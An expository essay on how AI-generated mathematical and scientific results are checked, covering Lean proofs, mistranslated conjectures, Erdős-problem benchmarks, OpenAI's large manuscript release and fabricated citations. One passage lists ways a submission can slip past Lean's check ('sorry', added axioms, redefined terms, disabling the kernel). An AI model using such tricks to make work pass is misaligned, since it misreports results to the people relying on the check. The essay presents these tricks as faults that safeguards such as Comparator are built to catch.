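Research proofs are longer, and fewer people can check them. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected. They also used 16 proofs that AI systems had written for First Proof, a set of research-level problems. Expert referees had marked 24 errors in those proofs. On both sets, block checking found more of the known errors than a plain judge did with the same share of false alarms. Some of the apparent false alarms in the published papers may be real errors that nobody has reported.

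Many failures in research-level proofs by models are omissions. *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes these proofs as "locally convincing yet globally incomplete", because a key lemma has no proof or a cited theorem doesn't support the claim. Its system keeps a list of such gaps and addresses the most serious first. It also checks whether the proof relies on an unstated interpretation that makes the problem trivial, which can happen even when every step is correct. Human experts accepted eight of the system's ten solutions in each of two batches of First Proof problems.

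A fifth of those solutions failed expert review even after several rounds of automatic criticism and repair. On problems where far fewer than eight in ten candidates are right, the precision formula implies that a checker with the same error rates would be wrong about a larger share of the proofs it accepts.

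## Checking answers with formal proof, tests and experiments

Models used as judges can repeat the mistakes of the model they check, and human referees also miss errors in long proofs. A stricter check in mathematics is to write the theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Programmers rely on tests and scientists on experiments, but tests and experiments both miss some wrong results.

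### How Lean checks a proof

This short Lean file proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k)
    (hb : ∃ k, b = 2 * k) : ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem that if the natural numbers a and b are each twice some number, then so is a + b. The proof names the halves of a and b as m and n, then gives m + n as half of a + b. The word "omega" runs a helper program that does routine arithmetic.

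Lean expands the proof into a chain of elementary inferences, and the kernel checks each one against the fixed rules of Lean's logic. A bug in the helper program can't make Lean accept a false proof, because the kernel checks the inferences the program produces. If a language model wrote m + n + 1 in the last line, omega would fail and Lean would return an error message, however confident the model's explanation sounded. A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through, which is one reason to keep the kernel small.

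A check that never accepts a wrong answer has $f = 0$ in the precision formula from the previous section, so its precision is 100% however few candidates are right. Suppose again that 5% of candidates are right and the system tries 50 of them. The system returned a wrong answer 68% of the time when its judge accepted 10% of wrong answers. If the check instead accepts every right candidate and no wrong ones, the system returns a right answer 92% of the time and no answer the other 8%.

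### Reading the error message and trying again

Lean's error messages also help a model find a proof. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple system that uses them. The model edits a Lean file, and after every edit Lean returns any errors and lists what remains to be proved. When the model submits the file, a separate program compares it with the original statement. If that program rejects the proof, a language model summarises what has worked and what has failed, and the next round starts from the summary. The loop continues until a proof passes or the money runs out. Some successful attempts took over 1,000 rounds or up to 95 hours.

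Results on *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of research mathematics written in Lean and maintained by Google DeepMind, suggest how much this feedback helps. On 100 statements that were not open problems, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% in a single reply and 68% when it could use Lean, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026). GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 26.5% to 62%. Models asked to recheck their own reasoning often fail because they can't find the mistake, whereas a Lean error shows them where a step failed.

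How a model receives the feedback also affects how many problems it solves. In AxProverBase, an older system, the model rewrites the whole proof after each round of errors, while h1 lets it make small edits. With the same model and a budget of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 undergraduate competition problems and h1 solved 69. A model may also stop too soon. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 73 of 100 advanced algebra problems in a general coding program with Lean tools, and 83 in h1, which starts another round whenever a proof fails the final check.

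### What the kernel does not check

When the kernel accepts a proof, it shows that one exact formal statement follows from certain axioms. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, stress that acceptance doesn't show whether the statement captures the intended problem, or whether the result is new or significant.

A submission can also get around the check. Lean lets a writer leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", or declare a new axiom, which could be the conjecture itself. The writer could also redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or switch off the kernel with a developer setting.

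*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) guards against these tricks with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly the statement in a trusted copy, with the same definitions and only Lean's three standard axioms. It then rechecks the whole proof with the kernel, away from any files the model could have changed. Software can rule out placeholders and extra axioms this way, but it can't establish that the trusted statement means what a mathematician intended.

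### Mistranslated statements

Some mistranslations come from Lean's conventions. Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers, so 1/2 × 2 equals 0. One entry in *Formal Conjectures* required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial also has a zero coefficient for every power above its highest, and zero is even, so no polynomial met the condition. Any claim about all such polynomials would have been true because there were none.

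Other translations leave out a condition. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 statements listed as open problems. It settled eight, but it also produced short disproofs of several statements that turned out to be faulty. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes, with a condition missing. Mathematicians have known since the 2000s that the conjecture is true, so the disproof immediately pointed to a mistranslation, whereas a disproof of a conjecture that is still open could be a real discovery.

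*Formal Conjectures* reports that 291 faulty statements have been fixed in a collection that now has 7,559. It traces 252 of these faults to the translation, 23 to conventions the source left unstated, and 16 to the source itself. An audit of the 100 statements used in the test above found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven differed slightly but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three made a weaker claim than intended. People review every contribution to the collection, so unreviewed translations may well be worse.

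The rate of translation errors also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses 492 conjectures about integer sequences that an AI agent translated into Lean. The paper describes the risk of error as relatively low because these statements mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, while statements in other fields need long chains of definitions.

A few faulty statements can account for many of the accepted proofs, because translation errors can make a statement easier to prove. Suppose that such errors have made 3% of 1,000 open conjectures easy, and that a model can settle all of those but only 3% of the others. The kernel then accepts 30 proofs of faulty statements and 29 of faithful ones, so about half of the accepted proofs don't settle the original conjectures.

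To catch such faults, contributors prove simple facts that should follow from a new definition. The collection now has over 2,000 of these tests. Contributors also run automatic provers on the open problems and inspect any success by hand.

### Erdős problem 728

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Problem 728 asks how large the gap $a+b-n$ can be when

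$$a!\,b! \quad\text{divides}\quad n!\,(a+b-n)!$$

The factorial $n!$ is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to $n$. For example, with $a = 5$, $b = 3$ and $n = 6$, the left side is 720 and the right side is 1,440, so the condition holds and the gap is 2.

The question is trivial without a further restriction, because if $a = n$, both sides equal $n!\,b!$ and the gap is $b$, which can be arbitrarily large. The website's wording was vague, and it was unclear which version Erdős had intended.

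*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an argument in ordinary mathematics, and Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, had turned it into Lean. People on the website's forum agreed that the proof was a partial result, since it settled one reading of the problem but not the main one. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to the version they had agreed was the main one, and Aristotle produced a second proof on 6 January.

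The second proof requires both $a$ and $b$ to lie between $\varepsilon n$ and $(1-\varepsilon)n$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$ below one half, which rules out the trivial case. It shows that the gap can still be close to any chosen multiple of $\log n$, for infinitely many $n$. Both proofs were formally valid, so people who knew the problem had to judge which one answered it.

People also had to check whether the result was new. A forum member searched the literature and found no earlier solution, though a search can't prove that none exists. The argument resembled work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. When forum members asked him about it, he said that a modification of his method should give a similar result, and he then wrote it up. Sothanaphan, with help from ChatGPT, translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics so that others could understand it.

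Rediscovery of known results is a wider problem. *Formal Conjectures* set aside 100 statements thought to be open as a fixed test. Since then, 17 have moved to the solved list, including three that had already been settled in the literature.

### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős*, published in September 2026, tests models on harder problems from the same website. Bloom selected 68 open conjectures, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. Most of the Lean statements came from *Formal Conjectures*. Software translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom checked them. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

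A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Problem 74 is about colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Erdős and his colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if it was nearly two-colourable. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are enough if every finite part of the network is close enough to two-colourable. It also proved the conjecture in problem 126, which is about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers. The two solutions cost $218 and $247.

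Of Astra's other 66 attempts, 65 ended without a verified proof, so nobody could mistake those for solutions. If the models had written ordinary proofs, experts would have had to read each one to find the few that were right.

The budget was not quite equal because the researchers didn't yet know Astra's prices and charged it at about half the true rate. Its failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572. To correct for this, they didn't count its one successful attempt, a verified disproof of problem 1 that cost $405. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the conjectures in total, including problem 1, which dates from 1931. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

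The score may understate the models' mathematical ability. Formal checking keeps out wrong proofs, but it also excludes correct arguments that a model can't write in Lean. This is especially likely if the argument uses standard results that Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, doesn't contain. Adamczewski and Bloom expect this to matter a good deal.

### Translating whole papers

A different task is to translate an existing proof. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, tried this with two recent research papers on four Erdős problems. Their system, which runs on GPT-5.5, divides the work among several agents. One drafts the definitions and intermediate results, another compares the main theorems with the paper, and others each prove a single result. Another repairs the draft when something doesn't fit.

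The system produced complete Lean proofs of all seven target theorems, proving 258 lemmas and theorems along the way. Its three runs cost $257, $189 and $624, or about $4 per result proved. Aristotle, the system that proved problem 728, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

Many of the difficulties were in the statements to be proved, not the proofs. One estimate in the draft was false, which an agent found by substituting values until the estimate reduced to 1 ≤ 0. In another case, the system had to prove an upper bound on the sum of an infinite series. Lean assigns a sum of zero to a series that doesn't converge, so the bound held even when the series had no sum. An agent detected this, and the system added the missing convergence condition.

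Language models made these comparisons with the papers, so they could have missed other mistranslations. Both papers are in number theory, and costs may be higher in fields that Mathlib covers less well.

### Software tests and numerical checks

Most software comes with tests instead of proofs. A test runs a program on particular inputs and compares the output with the expected result, so it can't reveal mistakes on untested inputs. Wrong programs passed the tests for this reason in the resampling experiments of Stroebl and colleagues.

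Tests can also reject correct programs, for instance by requiring a detail that the task never mentioned. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software repairs. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), at least 59.4% of those problems, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a pass could reflect memory.

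Numerical checks in mathematics have similar weaknesses. HorizonMath, a benchmark of open problems, accepts a proposed formula if it matches a known value to many decimal places. A match is strong evidence but not proof, because different numbers can agree to many places. For example, $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ is not a whole number, but it is within a trillionth of one. Another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, had to remove two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

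### Laboratory experiments

An experiment compares a claim with the world, which neither a proof nor a test suite can do. But measurements vary by chance, so an experiment can support a false claim or miss a true one. Suppose 10% of a model's hypotheses are true, and an experiment detects 80% of true effects and wrongly reports an effect for 5% of false hypotheses. The precision, or share of positive results that are right, is then 64%. If only 1% of the hypotheses are true, precision falls to 14%.

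Repeating the experiment helps if the errors are independent. In the 10% example, 97% of the hypotheses that pass twice would then be true. But a contaminated sample or a badly calibrated instrument can produce the same wrong result every time, just as a second judging model can repeat the first one's mistakes.

Experiments are also slow. Lean can return an error within seconds or minutes, and h1 can use hundreds of these errors in one attempt. A biologist may need to grow cells for days or weeks before learning that one hypothesis was wrong. A model can therefore propose hypotheses far faster than a laboratory can test them.

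### Which fields have a cheap and sound check

The table compares the checks by whether they let wrong results through and what they cost.

| Kind of work | Outside check | How a wrong result can pass | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics that Mathlib can express | Formal proof | Mistranslated statement, or a bug in the checker | A few dollars to hundreds per theorem |
| Problems with an exactly checkable solution, such as SAT | Direct computation | Faulty checking program | Very low |
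| Software | Test suite | A mistake that no test covers | Low once the tests exist |
| Other mathematics | Expert referees | An error or gap they overlook | Many hours of expert time |
| Experimental science | Experiments | Chance, or a flaw in the set-up | Often high, and slow |
| Interpretation in history, law or philosophy | Other people's judgement | Shared assumptions or missed evidence | Expert time |

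Only the first two kinds of work have a sound check that takes little effort, and even then someone has to state the problem correctly. Direct computation can confirm a solution but often can't show that none exists. Formal proof can do both, but only where Mathlib has the necessary definitions. Number theory and combinatorics account for over half of the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, while algebraic geometry, a large field of research, has 180. OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical manuscripts also included results without Lean proofs, which experts still need to check.

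Some software could move into the first group. If a programmer writes an exact specification of what a program must do, Lean can check a proof that the program meets it for every input. The specification can still be wrong, as the translation of a conjecture can, and much everyday software has no complete specification.

Software can only partly check a data analysis. It can confirm that the code runs and the arithmetic is right, but not that the data are unbiased or that the method suits the question. No outside procedure can settle whether the conclusion of interpretive work is right. A reader can check that a quotation is accurate or that a cited case exists, but must use judgement to decide whether the evidence supports the argument.

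## What unnoticed errors do to the production of new knowledge

Where no quick and reliable check exists, people have to find a model's errors. A common argument is that this limits what language models can add to knowledge. Open questions have no answer key, and most attempts to answer them fail, whether a person or a model makes them. A model that can't tell its failed attempts from its successful ones presents both in the same way, so experts have to spend time sorting them. The experts miss some errors, and later work then builds on those errors.

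The severity of the problem depends on how many of the claims are true, how long it takes to check one, how many errors the checkers miss, and how much later work relies on each result.

### Review hours per true result

If a share $p$ of a model's claims are true and reviewing one claim takes $c$ hours, reviewers spend on average

$$\text{hours per true result} = \frac{c}{p}.$$

If reviewing a claim takes ten hours, each true result takes an average of 154 hours of review when 6.5% of claims are correct, and 12.5 hours when 80% are. Both percentages come from research mathematics. The 6.5% is from a Google DeepMind project described below, and the 80% is the share of solutions to research-level problems that experts accepted from the system of Zhao and colleagues. Ten hours is an assumption, and a long proof can take far longer to review, but the lower percentage requires about twelve times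 as much review per true result however long each review takes.

A model that detected its own errors could reduce the time spent per true result without solving any more problems. Suppose it makes 1,000 claims, of which 65 are true, and withholds only false ones. Withholding half of the false claims would cut the time from 154 to 82 hours per true result, and withholding 90% would cut it to 24 hours. The model would have to withhold about 98% to reach 12.5 hours.

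These figures apply to reviewers who never make mistakes. If reviewers instead accept every true claim and 5% of the false ones, then by the precision formula, 99% of the claims they accept are right when 80% of all claims are true. When only 6.5% are true, 58% of the claims the same reviewers accept are right.

### Results that depend on other results

If a result depends on fifty others, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all fifty are right is $0.99^{50}$, or 61%. It would be 95% if each had a 99.9% chance of being right, and 8% if each had a 95% chance. The same formula applies to unnoticed errors in long tasks, with steps in place of published results.

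The calculation assumes that the new result depends on all fifty cited results and that their errors are independent. Many papers that cite fifty others depend on only a few of them, so the calculation overstates their risk of error. The errors may also not be independent. If all fifty results depend on one lemma with a 1% chance of being wrong and have no other weakness, there is a 99% chance that all of them hold, but if the lemma is wrong, all fifty proofs fail.

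Errors also take more work to correct the longer they go unnoticed. If two papers use a wrong result, two more papers use each of those, and so on, the error has reached 14 papers after three rounds. Some of their conclusions may still be true, since a theorem with a faulty proof can also have a correct proof, but someone has to check.

People publish errors too, so the new concern is mostly how fast models can add results. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives figures for arXiv, the site where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review. arXiv received 284,486 new papers in 2025, 53% more than in 2022, and the pace was another 30% higher in the first nine months of 2026. The number of published papers has also grown faster than the number of working scientists, so each scientist has more to review. These figures don't show how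 many of the papers involved a language model.

### The dispute over novel insights

The argument so far assumes that some of what models produce is new and worth finding. Early in 2025 Cole Wyeth, an AI researcher, doubted this, accepting that language models could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods but not that they could do novel research. Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of AI, replied that novel insights were plausible, though not certain. He argued that to predict text well, a model has to piece together a picture of the world from scattered information, and that this picture may contain things nobody has written down. Demski conceded that the experimental support for this was artificial, because it used questions whose answers people already knew.

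One example in that discussion came from the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who had asked OpenAI's o1-pro for ways to stop T cells, a type of immune cell, from becoming exhausted when they attack a tumour. He was impressed by the ninth idea, which was to expose the cells to escalating challenges and pay close attention to the intervals between them. The participant who posted the example admitted lacking the expertise to judge how new the idea was. Even if it was new, Unutmaz had picked it out from the others, which a reader without his training could not have done.

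Some people therefore want a model to produce and recognise insights about as often as a working scientist does. Others think a filter can do the recognising. If generating attempts takes little compute and the filter is good, it doesn't matter how many attempts fail, because nobody has to read the failures.

FrontierMath Erdős, the test on 68 open conjectures, supports the second view for problems that someone has stated correctly in Lean. Each attempt costs $300 and 3% succeed, so Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, which they consider modest for an important open problem. Lean rejects the failed attempts, so experts spend hardly any time on them. If a filter accepts some wrong answers, though, making attempts cheap doesn't raise the share of accepted answers that are correct.

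### Seven hundred open problems

The most complete count of a model's failures on open questions comes from Google DeepMind. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe running Aletheia, an agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open in early December 2025.

Aletheia writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it and revises it. Its verifier, which also works in ordinary language, marked 212 of the 700 responses as potentially correct. The researchers said they could not feasibly have evaluated all 700. Mathematicians, mostly working outside their own fields, quickly narrowed the 212 down to 27. Specialists in the relevant areas then examined those 27 closely and consulted outside experts when they weren't sure a solution was new.

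Twelve of the 212 responses were too ambiguous to grade, for instance because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 (6.5% of the 200) answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 were valid but mathematically meaningless because they solved a misread version of the problem, which was often trivial.

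The table shows how many hours of review each meaningful result would require if reviewing one answer takes ten hours, depending on which answers reach the reviewers.

| Answers that reviewers have to read | Number | Meaningfully correct | Hours per meaningful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 700 | 1.9% | 538 |
| Accepted by Aletheia's verifier and gradable | 200 | 6.5% | 154 |
| Technically correct | 63 | 21% | 48 |

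The first row assumes that the 488 responses the verifier rejected, which the team did not check, contained nothing of value. If so, the verifier reduced the checking required by a factor of 3.5, even though more than two thirds of the answers it accepted were wrong. The last row shows that even with a perfect check of the mathematics, nearly four out of five of the answers that passed would fail to address the intended question. Feng and colleagues stress that formal verification can't detect that a question has been misread or that a result is already known.

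Reviewing in stages takes less time. If the first look at each of the 212 responses had taken one hour and a closer examination of each of the 27 had taken ten, the total would have been 482 hours, or 37 hours for each meaningful result. Reviewers can discard a correct solution after a quick first look, and the team accepted that risk.

The longest and hardest part was checking whether a correct solution was new and answered the intended question. Eight of the 13 problems already had a solution in the literature. Aletheia had found the published solution for five and worked out its own for three. The other five problems had solutions or partial solutions that seemed new. The team had once counted nine, but the number fell as it and outside experts found more earlier work.

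In one case, two authors had answered the question in a passing remark in 1981, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Another problem, number 397, was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. A model may absorb such solutions in training and later reproduce them without credit, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They found no sign in the record of Aletheia's reasoning that it had copied a solution directly, but they couldn't rule out an indirect influence.

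Some of the 50 misreadings occurred because the researchers hadn't given Aletheia the website's definitions, and it often chose another accepted meaning of a technical term. Better instructions should prevent these misreadings. Other faults came from the website or from Erdős. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as listed, and the listing accurately copied a 1995 paper, but Erdős had misstated his own question in that paper.

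The 13 solved problems are also a poor measure of Aletheia's ability to prove things. Jiang and colleagues point out that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody had established that all 700 problems were open. The five new results weren't important either. Feng and colleagues write that none of them would make a research paper by itself and that the right expert could easily have solved any of the five problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) makes a similar assessment of the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, which mathematicians generally regard as relatively easy.

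The team published all these figures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. People who claim that AI accelerates science usually count the cases in which a model was faster than a person, but leave out the hours spent checking wrong answers, tracking down subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions.

### First Proof

First Proof, a set of ten research-level questions, avoids most of those difficulties. The specialists who wrote the questions had already solved them. They released the questions on 5 February 2026 and the solutions eight days later. The graders therefore knew what each question meant and had a correct solution to compare answers with.

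Answers from Aletheia, by then running on Gemini 3 Deep Think, are recorded for six of the ten problems. Experts unanimously accepted five, and five of seven experts accepted the other. If five of the six are right and each review takes ten hours, reviewers would spend 12 hours per correct result, compared with 154 in the Erdős project. The count takes the better of two attempts at each problem, so someone reading both might have found more errors.

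The improvement may have come from the newer underlying model or from the much cleaner questions, and six answers are too few to tell which. In the Erdős project, 31.5% of the graded answers were technically correct, so most would have failed even without misread questions and known results.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten problems and that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Even experts can disagree, and they split five to two in a vote on one of Aletheia's proofs.

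### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model on the code-sharing site GitHub, far more than any group of referees could read quickly. It grouped them into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems during an internal evaluation and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

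If correct, some of the claims would be among the most important in their fields. One manuscript claims a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where the Riemann hypothesis also rules them out. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said a person who proved this would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

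The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer assumptions, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematician Alex Townsend said he wasn't surprised that one error had spread to several manuscripts, and thought OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first.

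Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026) says that experts detected the errors. Either way, the model had presented the faulty proof as complete, and someone found the mistake after publication.

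The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because OpenAI had made these changes within about two days, when hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the papers. The November article still lists three withdrawals and also mentions manuscripts that OpenAI corrected because their flaws had invalidated the conclusions. A count may stay low because the papers are sound or because few people have finished checking them.

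### How much of the release has been checked

The strongest evidence for the results comes from formal proofs in Lean, which cover about 42% of the main results, according to the November article. If that share also holds for the families, roughly 216 of the 372 lack a formal proof. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that some unformalised results may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

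*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the families, chosen because their problems are prominent. An AI system read each one and traced the main new techniques, and a second stage compared the theorem statements and selected arguments with the manuscripts. Half of the 38 main results were labelled as having a formal proof, but the survey only partly inspected two of those. Nobody ran the Lean files for the survey. The repository's own catalogue marks the review status of its formal proofs as "unchecked".

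Some manuscripts run to 170 or 200 pages. If an expert needed 100 hours, which is a guess, to review each of the 216 families without a formal proof, the work would take 21,600 hours, or about 12 years full-time. The model would have used a few hours of computing on each result. Mathematicians will start with the results that interest them, so an error in an obscure lemma could go unnoticed for a long time.

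According to Infobae, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found only seven relevant and only one with a formal proof. Poor writing slows this checking further. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible and, as a journal editor, would have thrown it away. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the results, and its response described at least one of the high-profile ones as a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence because models are unreliable at judging research proofs, so it doesn't settle whether the result is correct.

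People are already building on the release. Xie took a lemma from a manuscript about circuits, the networks of simple logical operations that computers are made of, and used it to derive a new lower bound on the size of certain circuits. The proof of the bound is to appear in a separate paper. The survey doesn't certify the manuscripts' proofs, so an error in the lemma could leave the bound unproven. But a flawed manuscript can still be worth reading, because a lemma may be valid even if the main argument fails.

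The release also leaves out information that would help readers judge it. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts or named the model. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how often the model's claims are right before selection, a figure used in the precision formula. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times.

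### What the cases mean for mathematics

If novel research includes proving previously unproved theorems, GPT-6 Astra's verified solutions to open Erdős problems are strong evidence against Wyeth's position. A defender of that position could answer that models still combine known methods. Feng and colleagues found that several of the solutions to Erdős problems closely followed earlier human arguments. In a survey, Xie classes some of the techniques in OpenAI's manuscripts as new, but calls these assessments provisional because they rest on limited literature searches.

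Choosing good questions is a separate ability from answering them. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures how well a model solves problems, not how well it finds them, and that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model also came up with some of the questions it answered, because those questions are very specific or go against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

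Models only partly meet the demand that they also recognise their successes. Aletheia's verifier removed most of the bad answers to the Erdős problems, but most of the answers it kept were still wrong. Aletheia was much more selective on First Proof, where it gave six answers. OpenAI's model produced enough sound work that Sutherland expects most of its work to hold up, but it also presented a proof with a sign error as finished and used the same construction in two more papers.

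In mathematics, a filter can therefore do part of the sorting. Lean can check an argument with little effort, but people still have to judge its meaning, novelty and usefulness. As models get better at proving things, mathematicians will spend a larger share of their time on those judgements.

Formal proof also limits the damage errors do when results depend on one another. If each of fifty results has a Lean proof and a correct statement, the chance that all fifty hold is close to 100%, not 61%. When someone finds a fault in a formal library, Lean can recheck everything that depends on the repaired part and identify the proofs that no longer work. Ordinary papers can't be rechecked this way, so researchers have to work out for themselves which later results still hold.

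### Fields without a cheap check

Researchers in most other fields can't filter results this way, so more errors may reach print and stay there. Even fabricated references, which are among the easiest errors to detect, get published. An audit in *The Lancet* examined 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and found 4,046 references to nonexistent works in 2,810 of them, according to Business Standard's *Audit finds 3,000 biomedical papers with fake citations amid AI surge*. The rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026.

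The sharpest increase in fake references began in mid-2024, when AI writing tools were spreading. The timing suggests that these tools caused the increase but doesn't prove it, and the audit didn't establish who or what wrote each reference. In one paper, 18 of 30 references were fake. Other papers already cite some of the fabricated works, and some of these works appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatment. Peer review missed these references even though a program can check in seconds whether a reference exists, and a wrong statistical model or a misread scan is much harder to spot.

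AI reviewers can find some of those errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93 because they missed partly different errors. The seven that no system found were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. A reviewer has to know what should be there to notice an omission, whereas a wrong number is visible on the page. Missing steps are also a common fault in research-level proofs by models.

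Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the test doesn't show how much work the tools would save. A tool that flagged every sentence would catch all 100 errors but save no work. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones researchers make.

Models doing empirical research can check many things automatically and still report something wrong. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of agents on open scientific problems, includes the log of an agent finishing a report on a statistical method. By step 1,278, it had records of 60 experimental runs and 73 audits. It then noticed that its previous rounds had only repeated the same mechanical checks, so it read the compiled report instead and found two errors they had missed. The description of the algorithm was out of date, and a proof was wrong for the method it described because the agent had switched methods without updating the text.

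In experimental science, testing a wrong idea often takes much more time and money than proposing it. The experiment described in the previous section detects 80% of true effects and wrongly reports an effect for 5% of false hypotheses. If 1% of a model's hypotheses are true, a laboratory would need 125 such experiments on average to confirm one of them, and would also get about six false findings. If each experiment took two weeks, confirming one true hypothesis would take nearly five years of laboratory time. If 20% of the model's hypotheses were true, the laboratory would need about six experiments, or three months, and would get one false finding for every four true ones.

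Empirical fields have some protection that mathematics lacks. An experiment that relies on a false finding will often fail, so researchers learn that something is wrong, whereas a theorem that rests on a false lemma can look sound. Scientists also seldom build on a chain of fifty results that must all be exactly true. But a failed experiment doesn't show which assumption was false, and the researchers may blame their own technique. In history, law and philosophy, usually no experiment can expose an error, so it remains until someone returns to the evidence and disagrees.
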